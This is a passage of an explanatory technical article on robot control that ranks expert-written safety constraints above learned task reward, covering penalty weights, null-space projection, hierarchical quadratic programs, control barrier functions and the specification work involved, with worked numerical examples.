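# Ranking Safety Constraints Above Task Reward in Robot Control

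## What does it mean to rank safety above a robot's task?

Ranking safety constraints above task reward is a way of controlling robots that learn. Human experts write down the safety requirements, such as staying clear of a wall or keeping a joint within its range, and rank them first. The robot learns a lower-priority task by trial and error, and pursues it using only the freedom of movement that the requirements leave. No gain at a lower priority can justify any loss at a higher one. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

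### Robots that learn by trial and error

The clearest case is a robot arm, a chain of rigid links connected by motorised joints that runs from a fixed base to a gripper or other tool. Putting a tool at any position and angle takes six independent motions, so most industrial arms have at least six joints. An arm with seven has one more than this requires, so its elbow can swing while the gripper stays still, much as a person can keep a palm flat on a table and move the elbow. Engineers call this extra freedom redundancy. It is a large part of why a ranking can work, since an arm that can meet a safety requirement in many ways can use the one that also suits its task.

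A robot needs a rule that turns what it senses into commands for those joints many times a second. When the rule is learned, researchers call it a policy. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward, a number that encodes the task, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. For a reaching task, the reward might grow as the gripper nears its target. To find out which adjustments help, the robot has to try motions whose results nobody knows yet.

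*Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* (Lundell, Krug and colleagues, 2018) calls learning by trial and error "inherently unsafe". The study taught a seven-joint arm to reach and grasp, and a robot at that stage cannot predict what its exploratory motions will do. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) states that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Such a trial does no damage in simulation, but on a real arm it may break the gripper or hurt someone standing beside it.

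### A safety rule as a formula

A constraint is a limit on the robot's behaviour, and a controller can only use it as arithmetic. Lundell and colleagues start from a task function e(q), a formula of the joint positions q whose value measures how far a requirement is from being met. Their example is a flat plane. Let n be the direction at right angles to the plane, d the plane's offset, and p(q) the position of the gripper when the joints stand at q. Then

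e(q) = nᵀp(q) − d

is the gripper's distance from the plane, with a sign for the side it is on. Driving e to zero puts the gripper on the plane. If n points into a wall, keeping e below zero keeps the gripper out of it.

Their controller commands joint speeds, so it also needs to know how fast e changes as the joints turn. The Jacobian, J, supplies this. For a single wall it is one row of numbers, one per joint, and multiplying it by the joint speeds gives the speed of approach. Take an arm with two joints and J = (0.4, 0.2), in metres per radian. Turning the first joint at 1 radian per second brings the gripper closer at 0.4 m/s. A limit of 0.1 m/s on the approach becomes the inequality

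0.4 × (speed of joint 1) + 0.2 × (speed of joint 2) ≤ 0.1.

Many pairs of joint speeds satisfy the constraint. For example, turning the first joint at 1 and the second at −2 leaves the distance unchanged at that instant. These motions make up the constraint's null space, and the robot can use them for other purposes.

A safety limit can hold more or less firmly, whatever its rank, because models are imperfect and sensors are noisy. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review written to give control engineers and machine-learning researchers a shared vocabulary, distinguishes three strengths. Let c be the amount by which the robot exceeds its limit, so that c ≤ 0 means it complies.

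| Constraint | Formula | At the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | c ≤ 0 at every step | The gripper never approaches faster than 0.1 m/s |
| Probabilistic | Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step | It complies with probability p, say 0.99 |
| Soft | c ≤ ε, with a penalty that grows with ε | It may exceed 0.1 m/s, at a price |

The guarantee in the middle row is weaker than it looks. At 100 commands a second, a controller takes 1,000 steps in ten seconds, so a 99 per cent guarantee at each step allows about ten breaches.

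Hard limits suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision or a breach of a power system's voltage limits, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). They require an accurate model and make the robot cautious. Soft limits suit preferences, training in simulation, and breaches the robot can recover from, such as a small overshoot in speed. The review recommends soft penalties while a policy trains and a hard filter on its commands once it is deployed. This is sensible for training in simulation, but an arm that learns on the real machine needs hard limits from the first attempt.

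### Penalty, budget or ranking

The easiest way to make a learning robot respect the wall is to put a penalty in the reward. Suppose the wall permits an approach speed v of at most 0.1 m/s, the learned task calls for 0.5, and the designer makes safety count ten times as much as the task. The robot then minimises

10(v − 0.1)² + (v − 0.5)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 22v = 3, so v is about 0.136 m/s, which is 36 per cent over the limit. If the task calls for 5 m/s and the weight stays the same, v rises to about 0.545 m/s, more than five times the limit. In general, with a weight w and a task demand D, the speed exceeds the limit by (D − 0.1)/(w + 1), so increasing the weight reduces the overshoot but never eliminates it.

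Under a strict ranking, the controller first finds every speed that meets the limit, which is everything up to 0.1, and then chooses the one closest to what the task calls for. The result is 0.1 whether the task calls for 0.5 or 5. Gu and colleagues classify this kind of correction, which moves an unsafe command to a nearby safe one, as action projection. Other methods rule out unsafe commands beforehand or replace them with a safe command from elsewhere.

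Part of the trouble is that squaring the penalty makes it tiny for small breaches. Suppose the designer instead sets a penalty of 10 for every metre per second over the limit. The best speed is then exactly 0.1 m/s for any demand up to 5.1 m/s, but it rises to 1.0 m/s at a demand of 6 m/s. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reaches the general result using a small simulated world in which a network should bring people water before it earns reward at its own task. A fixed penalty can suffice if the task's values are bounded and the penalty is large enough, but no fixed penalty suffices for arbitrary values. A designer who relies on one therefore has to know in advance how much reward the task can ever offer.

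Published reward functions suggest that designers often do not rank safety above the task. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine reward functions from research on self-driving cars to score two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. The trip with the crash scored higher under seven of the nine. By a rough estimate from accident statistics, none of the nine required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one came from a racing game, where this matters less. One reason for such lenient penalties is that a heavy penalty can teach an unskilled learner that the best policy is not to move.

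Raising the weight until the robot behaves safely is also slow. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a weight sets how much task performance is traded for the constraint, but not the level the constraint ends up at. In their example, finding a weight that removed half of a neural network's parameters took seven full training runs. On some problems no weight works. For example, minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, gives x = π/6. If a penalty replaces the limit, so that the objective becomes cos x + c·sin x, the minimum is at π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the limit, and at 0 for every c above 1, which is the worst possible result for the task. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for mere preferences. For firm requirements, they worry partly about accountability, because lowering a weight passes for routine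 tuning, whereas changing a limit from 0.1 to 0.2 is easy to see.

A second approach does state a level. It leaves the reward alone and requires that the expected total of some safety cost over a run not exceed a budget. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Its weakness is that the budget limits only an average. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that hits the wall in one run out of ten complies. Brunke and colleagues therefore put such budgets in their weakest class, beside soft penalties. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that multiple budgets have no order of priority. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adds that the problem has no solution when budgets conflict, and the formulation gives no basis for deciding which one to relax.

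*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows why the third approach, the strict ranking, differs from a penalty with an enormous weight. Classical decision theory assumes continuity, meaning that some gamble between a very good outcome and a very bad one is exactly as attractive as a middling outcome. Rewards that consist of a single number depend on this assumption. The paper keeps continuity only among safe outcomes and adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. No single reward can represent these preferences, which require two numbers compared in order.

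Taken literally, this rule lets the task count only when two options are exactly equally safe. A real robot runs some small risk in nearly everything it does, so two options would rarely have exactly the same probability of harm, and the task would rarely matter. Lundell and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking limits rather than probabilities. Every approach speed up to 0.1 m/s counts as fully compliant, so all of those speeds tie and the task decides among them.

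In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a ranking with a weighted sum in a driving simulator, training from recorded drives. With the weight on speeding fixed at 1, they tried weights on crashing of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000. None produced a satisfactory policy, and heavier weights did not reliably reduce violations. Training in ranked stages (first fewer crashes, then less speeding, then more reward) met the limits on both crashing and speeding. They tested this in only one simulated environment, against a baseline they built themselves. An individual drive can still end in a crash, because the limits apply to average costs estimated from data, and the last stage protects them with penalty weights that the algorithm adjusts during training. Controllers for robot arms can be stricter because they apply the ranking to every command. They either project low-priority commands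 into the null space of high-priority ones, as Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2022) describe in *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition*, or solve a short series of optimisation problems, one per priority level.

### Where the constraints come from

The constraints in a priority order can be predefined, learned, or a mix of both. A person writes down a predefined constraint before the robot learns or acts, like the 0.1 m/s limit at the wall. An algorithm infers a learned constraint from data, such as demonstrations, past failures or human labels. Lundell and colleagues put predefined constraints at the top, while Yang and colleagues rank costs that their algorithm estimates from recorded drives. Balogh's network combines the two approaches, because the definition of harm is fixed before learning starts and the network learns which actions lead to it.

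Most real constraints combine a part known beforehand with a part to be learned from data, and Brunke and colleagues write each constraint as the sum of the two. An engineer can state how fast a gripper may approach a wall, but how hard it may squeeze a ripe peach is probably easier to learn from examples. The predefined part is useful because it is in force before the first trial, when the robot has no experience of danger to learn from. However, its accuracy depends on how well the engineer knows where the wall is.

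### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

Papers on robot learning use "hierarchical" in two senses. In Lundell and colleagues' work, it means an order of priority among levels that all act on the same joints at the same time. Elsewhere, it means that a planner periodically sets goals and a faster controller below it carries them out. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024) uses the word in this second sense. One policy proposes intermediate goals on the way to a distant target, and another, trained to keep safety costs low, moves the robot towards them. The policy that proposes goals is the higher level, but that doesn't give it priority in the first sense.

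A robot can have both arrangements at once, with a planner that picks where the gripper should go and a ranked controller that moves it there without touching the wall. The terms then become confusing, because the wall constraint has the highest priority but is enforced by the "low-level" controller, the one closest to the motors.

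## How does a controller enforce the ranking at each moment?

A ranked controller recalculates the robot's joint speeds in every control cycle, usually hundreds of times a second. Each time, it must keep the part of the learned command that is compatible with the higher priorities and discard the rest. The oldest method, null-space projection, does this with one matrix multiplication. It works for requirements that hold a quantity fixed, but safety limits don't do that, so roboticists now mostly solve a series of small optimisation problems instead.

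### Null-space projection

For example, an arm might have two joints that turn in the same vertical plane and a gripper that holds a cup of water. The gripper's tilt is the sum of the two joint angles, so the Jacobian of the tilt is J = [1 1]. The top-priority task is to keep the tilt constant. A lower-priority learned policy commands joint speeds of (0.6, 0.2) rad/s, which would tip the cup at 0.8 rad/s.

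The controller multiplies this command by the null-space projector,

N = I − J⁺J.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a command unchanged. J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J, which converts a desired rate of tilt into the smallest joint speeds that produce it. To tilt at 1 rad/s with the least motion, each joint turns at ½ rad/s, so J⁺ is a column of two halves and J⁺J is a 2 × 2 matrix with ½ in every place. Multiplying the command by J⁺J gives (0.4, 0.4), the part that tips the cup. Subtracting that part leaves

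N(0.6, 0.2) = (0.2, −0.2).

These speeds add up to zero, so the cup stays level while the gripper moves. If the cup had tilted and had to rotate back at 0.1 rad/s, the controller would add J⁺ × 0.1 = (0.05, 0.05), for a total of (0.25, −0.15).

This method requires redundancy. An arm with a single joint has J = [1] and N = 0, so the projection erases every lower-priority command. *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach* (Patil, Funada and colleagues, 2025) gives the general count. If a robot has n joints and its top task fixes m₁ quantities, n − m₁ independent motions remain. A compatible second task that fixes m₂ quantities leaves n − m₁ − m₂. Once the tasks together fix n quantities, lower levels have no effect. For the seven-joint arm with its gripper held still, one motion remains, the swing of the elbow.

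Patil and colleagues multiply together the projectors of all the levels above a given one. With three or more levels, this always protects the top level but not always the ones in between. Suppose an arm has three joints, the top task fixes the sum of the first two angles, and the second task fixes the first angle. A third-level command to turn only the second joint passes through the second task's projector unchanged. The top task's projector then splits the motion between the first two joints, so the first angle changes. A recursion that Siciliano and Slotine published in 1991 avoids this by finding the second task's null space within the top task's null space, which in this example leaves only the third joint free.

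The plain pseudo-inverse suits an arm that takes joint speeds as commands. Many robots take torques instead, or behave as if springs pulled their joints towards a commanded position. On these robots, a lower-priority command can briefly disturb the top task before the arm settles, even if that command has no effect at rest. The remedy is to weight the pseudo-inverse by the robot's mass matrix for torque control and by its joint stiffness for spring-like control (Pang and Tedrake, 2021, *Easing Reliance on Collision-free Planning with Contact-aware Control*).

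### Why safety limits need more than projection

Staying clear of a wall is an inequality constraint, unlike keeping a cup level, which is an equality constraint. The gripper may move away from the wall at any speed and may approach it slowly. Projection cannot express this because it removes all motion along the protected direction. The table treats the wall from the previous section first as an equality and then as an inequality, with J = (0.4, 0.2) and an approach limit of 0.1 m/s.

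| Policy's command (rad/s) | After projection | With the limit as an inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the wall: (0.6, 0.2) | (0.04, −0.08) | (0.24, 0.02) |
| Away from the wall: (−0.6, −0.2) | (−0.04, 0.08) | (−0.6, −0.2) |

Under projection the arm can't even back away.

For years, roboticists handled inequality constraints such as obstacle avoidance with potential functions, which act like a repulsive force around each obstacle. Escande, Mansard and Wieber (2014), in *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, explain why this fails for safety. A potential function turns the inequality into an equality that applies even when the obstacle is far away, so at the top of the ranking it would needlessly take degrees of freedom from every task below. Engineers therefore placed it lower, where the robot avoids obstacles only if the tasks above leave enough degrees of freedom. Other researchers slowed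 each joint as it neared its limit, which fails when the motion goal and the limit are incompatible. Freezing a joint at its limit takes several rounds of calculation, and deciding when to release it is hard.

A quadratic program avoids these problems. It minimises a sum of squares subject to linear equalities and inequalities, so a limit can be included directly as a constraint. For the right-hand column of the table, it found the joint speeds closest to the policy's command among those that satisfy the limit. Pang and Tedrake show that when an arm keeps moving after it bumps into an obstacle, a quadratic program can cap the contact force, and the arm then separates from the obstacle more gently than it does under projection.

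### From task priority to hierarchical quadratic programs

Using a robot's spare joints for a second task goes back to Liégeois in 1977, according to Escande and colleagues. In 1981, Hanafusa, Yoshikawa and Nakamura used least squares to carry out the second task as well as the first allows, and Siciliano and Slotine extended this to any number of levels in 1991. These methods handled only equalities. Researchers who used quadratic programs to handle limits either could not rank the limits or had to give them all top priority.

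Kanoun, Lamiraux and colleagues, in *Prioritizing linear equality and inequality systems* (2009), removed this restriction by allowing equalities and inequalities at any level. They tested the method on motions for HRP-2, a humanoid robot that had to reach for a ball under a table while looking at it. Balance and collision avoidance came first, reaching second and looking third. When the robot's head came close to the table's edge, its gaze drifted off the ball, but its hand still reached the ball. With reaching and looking at the same level, the robot got stuck halfway, still looking at the ball but unable to touch it. Kanoun, Lamiraux and Wieber, in *Kinematic control of redundant manipulators* (2011), then generalised the task-priority framework to inequalities.

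The controller enforces the ranking by solving the levels of a hierarchical quadratic program in order. At each level k, the matrix A_k stacks the Jacobians of that level's requirements, b_k holds their limits, q̇ is the vector of joint speeds, and the slack variable w_k is the amount by which the robot misses each requirement.

Level 1: minimise ‖w₁‖² over q̇ and w₁, subject to A₁q̇ ≤ b₁ + w₁.

Level 2: minimise ‖w₂‖² over q̇ and w₂, subject to A₁q̇ ≤ b₁ + w₁* and A₂q̇ ≤ b₂ + w₂.

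At level k, the controller minimises ‖w_k‖² over q̇ and w_k, subject to A_kq̇ ≤ b_k + w_k and to A_jq̇ ≤ b_j + w_j* for every level j above k.

Level 1 finds the smallest possible miss, w₁*, where the star means that the value stays fixed at every later level. The joint speeds are not fixed until the last level, so each level passes a set of acceptable commands to the next, which keeps only the best of them. An equality such as "keep the tilt constant" is written as two inequalities, an upper and a lower bound. The learned command usually comes last, as the goal that q̇ equal the policy's output.

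Kanoun and colleagues prove that each level's solution set lies inside the set above it and is never empty. They also prove that all the best solutions at a level miss the same limits by the same amounts. Without this property, freezing the slack would be ambiguous, because two equally good solutions might break different limits.

Some designers give the highest requirements no slack at all. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a robot arm that a person holds by a handle, as in rehabilitation. No level of the ranking may relax collision avoidance or the limits on the joints' position, speed and torque. Below these constraints, the controller ranks the feel of the handle first, then a cap on the arm's kinetic energy, then the remaining joint motion. The energy cap is also a safety requirement,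 but it ranks below the feel of the handle, partly because nobody knows exactly how much energy is safe for a given person.

### How fast may the robot approach?

So far the wall's speed limit has been fixed, but it should depend on the gripper's distance h from the wall. This distance is h = −e, where e is the task function from the previous section. The robot is safe as long as h ≥ 0.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system never leaves its safe set if and only if h is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary. For the wall, this rule has no effect until the moment of contact, when a real arm can no longer stop in time. Extending the rule to every distance would make it impossible for the gripper to come any closer at all. The control barrier function condition lies between these extremes:

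ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is, the more slowly it may approach. More generally, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh.

To see that this is enough, multiply h by exp(αt). The derivative of the product is (ḣ + αh)·exp(αt), and the condition makes this zero or positive. The product therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), which means that

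h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−αt).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the gripper gets closer, but never reaches it. With h = 0.1 m and α = 1 per second, the condition is ḣ ≥ −0.1 m/s, which is the 0.1 m/s limit used so far. The gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m away, and at up to 2 cm/s when it is 2 cm away. If it starts 10 cm away and always moves as fast as the condition allows, it is 3.7 cm away after one second and 0.5 cm away after three.

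Since h shrinks at the speed of approach, ḣ = −Jq̇ and the condition becomes Jq̇ ≤ αh. This inequality is linear in the joint speeds, so it can go directly into level 1. Escande and colleagues use an inequality of the same form for joint limits and obstacles, citing a 1987 paper by Faverjon and Tournassoud, so roboticists had the formula long before it got its current name.

α determines how late and how hard the robot brakes. At the limit, the speed is αh and the deceleration is α²h. At 10 cm away, α = 1 allows the gripper to travel at 0.1 m/s and requires very gentle braking of 0.1 m/s². With α = 10, the gripper may travel at 1 m/s but must then brake at 10 m/s², about the acceleration of gravity.

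Ames and colleagues put the barrier condition into a quadratic program that makes the smallest change to an existing controller's command. Such a safety filter is a two-level ranking, with the barrier condition above the existing command. Robots that take torque commands need a longer formula, because torque affects the distance only through acceleration. In *Perception-less Terrain Adaptation through Whole Body Control and Hierarchical Optimization* (2016), Bellicoso, Gehring and colleagues handle this by predicting each position a set number of control cycles ahead from its current speed and acceleration, and keeping the predicted position within its limits.

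### One control cycle

Suppose the arm with the cup is 2 cm from the wall and neither joint can turn faster than 1 rad/s. At the start of the cycle, the controller reads the joint angles, computes the distance and both Jacobians, and runs the policy, which again outputs (0.6, 0.2). With α = 1, the barrier condition allows an approach speed of up to 0.02 m/s. The controller then solves three levels.

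| Level | Requirement | Smallest miss | Joint speeds still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wall and joint speeds | 0.4q̇₁ + 0.2q̇₂ ≤ 0.02, with both speeds between −1 and 1 | 0 | All pairs within these limits |
| 2. Cup | q̇₁ + q̇₂ = 0 | 0 | (s, −s), with s from −1 to 0.1 |
| 3. Policy | (q̇₁, q̇₂) = (0.6, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, −0.1) |

The motors receive (0.1, −0.1). The cup stays level, and the gripper approaches the wall at exactly 0.02 m/s. At 10 cm from the wall, s could go up to 0.5, and the motors would receive (0.2, −0.2), the same as under projection.

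The frozen slack matters when a level's requirement can't be fully met. Suppose the cup has tipped and level 2 now requires a correction of 1 rad/s. Within the wall and speed limits, the arm can manage at most 0.55 rad/s, with joint speeds of (−0.45, 1). The controller records the shortfall of 0.45 rad/s as slack and freezes it. Only that pair of joint speeds keeps the shortfall that small, so the policy has no influence on the robot in this cycle.

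### What the ranking guarantees

In every cycle, the controller issues joint speeds that satisfy its model of the top-level limits, whatever the policy outputs. Lundell and colleagues rely on this when they state that no exploration strategy can violate the avoidance tasks. A policy with random weights or a programming error can still choose poor motions, but only from those the controller allows. Four conditions determine whether this keeps the real gripper off the real wall.

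First, the top level must be feasible. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) proves that a ranked set of constraints has a solution exactly when the top set is not empty. Adding slack to the top level always produces a command, but that command may breach a safety limit, and choosing which limit to relax is a separate problem. Feasibility is easy to achieve for an arm that takes speed commands among stationary obstacles, because standing still gives ḣ = 0, which satisfies the barrier condition at any safe distance. It is much harder to achieve around people, because someone who walks towards the arm at 1 m/s reduces h even if the arm stands still, and the arm may be unable to retreat fast enough.

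The model also has to be correct. If the wall is 2 cm closer than the map shows, the gripper will touch it at up to 2 cm/s while the controller still calculates that it is meeting the constraint. The controller provides no protection against obstacles missing from its constraints, and in Escande and colleagues' experiments someone had to specify each pair of robot part and object to check. Once the sensors detect a breach, the barrier condition helps the robot recover. At h = −0.01 m it requires ḣ ≥ 0.01 m/s, so the robot must back away. Ames and colleagues call this a practical advantage because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set.

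The solver only produces numbers, and a separate motor controller has to turn them into motion, so that controller must track them accurately. If every joint runs 20 per cent too fast, α effectively rises from 1 to 1.2 per second and h still never reaches zero. A steady drift of 0.01 m/s towards the wall is worse, because the condition then balances the drift only at h = −0.01 m, and the gripper ends up pressing against the wall as if its target were 1 cm inside it. Placing the wall 1 cm closer in the model would compensate.

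The last condition is a fast enough control rate. The derivation assumes that the command changes continuously, but a real controller holds each command for a short time Δt. At the maximum approach speed, the distance goes from h to (1 − αΔt)h in one cycle, so αΔt must not exceed 1. With α = 1 and 100 cycles a second, the distance shrinks by 1 per cent per cycle, which is harmless. With α = 20 and ten cycles a second, αΔt is 2, and a gripper 1 cm from the wall would be 1 cm past its surface before the next command. Delays between sensing and acting cause similar problems. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a review of practical challenges, cites separate theory for controllers that act at intervals and for delayed commands.

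The theorem in Ames and colleagues also requires that the function h be smooth and have a non-zero slope at the boundary, and that the command not change abruptly as the state changes. The distance between flat-sided objects is not always smooth, because the closest points may jump from one corner to another. Kanoun and colleagues used a collision-avoidance method designed for such shapes.

The guarantee does not cover finishing the task. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (Jauhri, Prasad and Chalvatzaki, 2026) calls hierarchical quadratic programs "purely myopic" because they choose the robot's motion at each moment separately. The robot may therefore reach a cupboard handle in a posture that is useless for opening the door.

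### Singularities and regularisation

When an arm is almost straight, turning its joints barely moves the gripper along the arm's length. Engineers call the fully straight position a singularity because the Jacobian loses one of its independent directions there. Near a singularity, moving the gripper in that direction requires very high joint speeds. For example, if a joint moves the gripper only 0.01 m per radian, it must turn at 10 rad/s to move the gripper at 0.1 m/s.

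Lundell and colleagues deal with this by adding a term λ‖q̇‖² to what each level minimises, so that large joint speeds have a cost. This is called regularisation. For a single joint that moves the gripper by j metres per radian, with a desired gripper speed v, the answer becomes

q̇ = jv / (j² + λ).

With λ = 0.01, the joint near the singularity turns at about 0.1 rad/s instead of 10. This setting also reduces accuracy everywhere else. For example, a joint with j = 0.4 turns at 0.235 rad/s instead of 0.25, which is 6 per cent too slow.

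At the safety level, the extra term causes no error as long as standing still satisfies the limits, because both terms are then zero at q̇ = 0. If safety requires movement, such as a retreat from someone's hand, the extra term makes the retreat slightly too slow, and the controller locks in that shortfall as if it were unavoidable. Keeping λ small therefore matters more at the top of the ranking than at the bottom. Arnström and Garofalo add the same kind of term for another reason. Without it, many commands may be equally good, and the choice between them can make the robot's motion irregular.

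Escande and colleagues list two alternatives: capping the joint speeds or accelerations, and detecting tasks near a singularity and removing them from the hierarchy.

### Computing time

The controller must finish all of this before the next cycle begins. In 2009, Kanoun and colleagues' program took about four times as long to compute a motion as the robot would take to perform it. The basic method is slow partly because the top-level limits reappear in every later problem. The solver must also determine which limits are binding at each level, and it may revise that set repeatedly. If a humanoid stretches one hand forward and then the other far back, the front edge of its balance region becomes binding, then the back edge.

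Escande and colleagues built a solver that treats all the levels as one problem and starts from the previous cycle's list of binding limits. Their solver took an average of 0.59 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 2.61 for the older method, on three movements of the HRP-2 robot, which has 36 degrees of freedom. The previous list was still correct in over 97 per cent of cycles. They ran the controller on the real robot at 200 cycles a second.

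Some calculations take longer than the average, and nobody can say in advance how many revisions the list will need. In one simulation, the list needed nine revisions, which took 1.6 milliseconds. Escande and colleagues therefore allowed only one revision per cycle and left the rest to the following cycles, and they saw no perceptible change in the robot's behaviour. A command from an unfinished calculation is only close to the correct one, so a designer who uses this shortcut should leave a small safety margin.

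The method then spread to robots that take torque commands, where the loop is faster and errors in the model matter more. Herzog, Righetti and colleagues (2013) simplified the optimisation enough to balance a humanoid with it inside the torque loop. Bellicoso and colleagues solved 11 priority levels 400 times a second on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They ranked the equations of motion first and low contact forces last. They also ranked limits on leg extension above the body's height and tilt, so the body tipped down towards the foot when the robot stepped off a 14 cm ledge it had not sensed. This let the leg reach the ground.

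General-purpose solvers still needed a lot of computation to handle inequalities below the top level. Arnström and Garofalo compared their new solver with two established ones on random problems with ten levels and 50 variables. Theirs was faster, and the difference grew as the share of inequalities increased. In a simulated car, it resolved six levels of conflicting constraints within the 10 milliseconds available, although it took longer when there were more conflicts.

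### Jumps when the order changes

Escande and colleagues prove that the command changes smoothly with the robot's position while the list of priorities stays the same, except at the instant a singularity appears or disappears. Their proof does not cover adding or removing a task. Suppose the arm from the earlier example picks up the cup, and the tilt task enters the ranking above the policy. The command switches from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, −0.2) in a single cycle. At 200 cycles a second, both joints would have to change speed at 80 rad/s², which is more than most arms can manage. The arm then fails to follow its commands accurately, as the safety guarantee depends on it doing.

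The usual remedy is to phase changes in. Spreading the switch over half a second reduces the acceleration to 0.8 rad/s², but the cup tips a little in the meantime because the ranking isn't strict during the transition. Bellicoso and colleagues do something similar with ANYmal, gradually lowering the permitted contact force to zero before a foot lifts and raising it again after touchdown. *Whole-body hierarchical motion and force control for humanoid robots* describes a controller that can change several priorities at once and switch tasks on or off while the robot moves.

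Safety limits in barrier form mostly avoid this problem because they can stay in the top level permanently. At α = 1, an arm 3 m from a wall can approach it at up to 3 m/s. A slow arm never reaches that speed, so the constraint has no effect until the arm gets close, and then it tightens gradually.

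## What must a human expert write down, and how much work is it?

For each safety constraint, an expert supplies a formula, its Jacobian, a limit, a gain and a priority level. For a wall, this fits on a few lines. Most of the work is probably describing the robot and the people around it, choosing margins and testing the result. Researchers have published very few figures for how long any of this takes.

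### From a sentence to a constraint

Suppose the requirement is "keep the gripper on this side of the plane", and the plane is a wall 0.80 m in front of the arm's base. In e(q) = nᵀp(q) − d, the expert sets n = (1, 0, 0), the forward direction, and d = 0.80 m. The formula for p(q) comes from the lengths of the arm's links and the way its joints connect them. The task function is then

e(q) = x(q) − 0.80,

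where x(q) is the forward position of a reference point on the gripper.

This limit would stop the reference point at the wall, after the fingers had hit it. If the gripper extends 6 cm beyond the reference point and the expert allows 2 cm for calibration and tracking errors, d drops to 0.72 m. With the reference point at x = 0.62 m, e is −0.10 m, so the gripper may move another 10 cm.

Software can derive the Jacobian from the same formula for p(q). Let J_p be the matrix that converts joint speeds into the velocity of the reference point. Then J = nᵀJ_p, which for this wall is the top row of J_p. For the two-joint arm used earlier, J = (0.4, 0.2). With a gain of α = 1 per second and 10 cm remaining, the reference point can approach the wall at no more than 0.1 m/s.

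The expert puts this constraint in level 1, above the learned task. A mistake as small as the wrong sign on n would place the limit 0.72 m behind the base and leave the real wall unprotected.

Even a correct version doesn't keep the elbow out of the wall. The expert needs a similar inequality for every part of the arm that could hit the wall, and usually gets these by covering the arm with simple shapes such as spheres. Eight spheres and ten obstacles give 80 distances, not counting those between parts of the arm that could hit each other. Software can generate the inequalities, but someone has to choose the shapes. Spheres that are too large keep the robot out of space it could use, and gaps between spheres leave parts of the arm unprotected.

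### What one arm in a shared workspace needs

*SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for building safe controllers for humanoid robots. It divides a safety-critical set-up into the state of the robot and its surroundings, a model of how both move, the objectives and constraints, the sensor measurements, and the controller. For a single arm that works beside a person, the list is roughly as follows, with illustrative examples.

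| The expert supplies | Example | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot model | Link lengths, joint ranges, top speeds | Every distance and Jacobian is wrong |
| Collision shapes | Eight spheres on the arm, one on the object it holds | An uncovered part can hit something |
| Fixed obstacles | Wall, table and shelf as planes and boxes | The arm hits whatever is missing |
| Moving obstacles | The person's hands, arms and head as spheres | The arm avoids a hand but not a head |
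| Sensors | A camera, and a rule for when its view is blocked | The controller works from an old position |
| Margins | 2 cm for the wall, more for people | Contact, or an arm that can barely work |
| Gains and speed limits | α = 1 per second | Late, hard braking or needless slowness |
| Priority levels | Collisions first, then the cup, then the policy | The wrong requirement gives way |
| Fallback | Stop or retreat if level 1 has no solution | No usable command |
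| Tests | Slow approaches to each obstacle from several sides | Other mistakes go unnoticed |

Several entries depend on each other. If a hand can move at 1 m/s and the system takes 0.1 seconds to sense it and react, the hand can travel 10 cm in that time. The margin for people then has to be at least 10 cm, and a slower camera would require a larger margin.

The expert must also choose how much detail to include in the robot model, because a complete one would be too complicated to use. Sun and colleagues used a humanoid with 29 joints but modelled it as a moving base with two arms and a waist, with 20 independent motions in total. They left the details of walking to the manufacturer's software. In one test, a headset tracked a person's hands, and the controller treated them as obstacles. When a hand came closer than a set distance, the robot moved its arms and waist away, then returned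 to its task once the hand withdrew.

### Rules that people can read and change

This work produces constraints that other people can inspect. For example, anyone can check d with a tape measure. If the wall moves 10 cm closer, the expert changes one number, and the controller applies the new limit in the next cycle. The policy doesn't need retraining for the new limit to hold, although it may perform its task less well until it has been trained in the smaller space.

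Rules can be readable without being geometric. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) wrote each rule as a small separate program that waits for certain events and can block others. Their wheeled robot could drive forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. Even policies that usually reached their target wasted time by turning back and forth, turning the long way round, or turning when the way ahead was clear.

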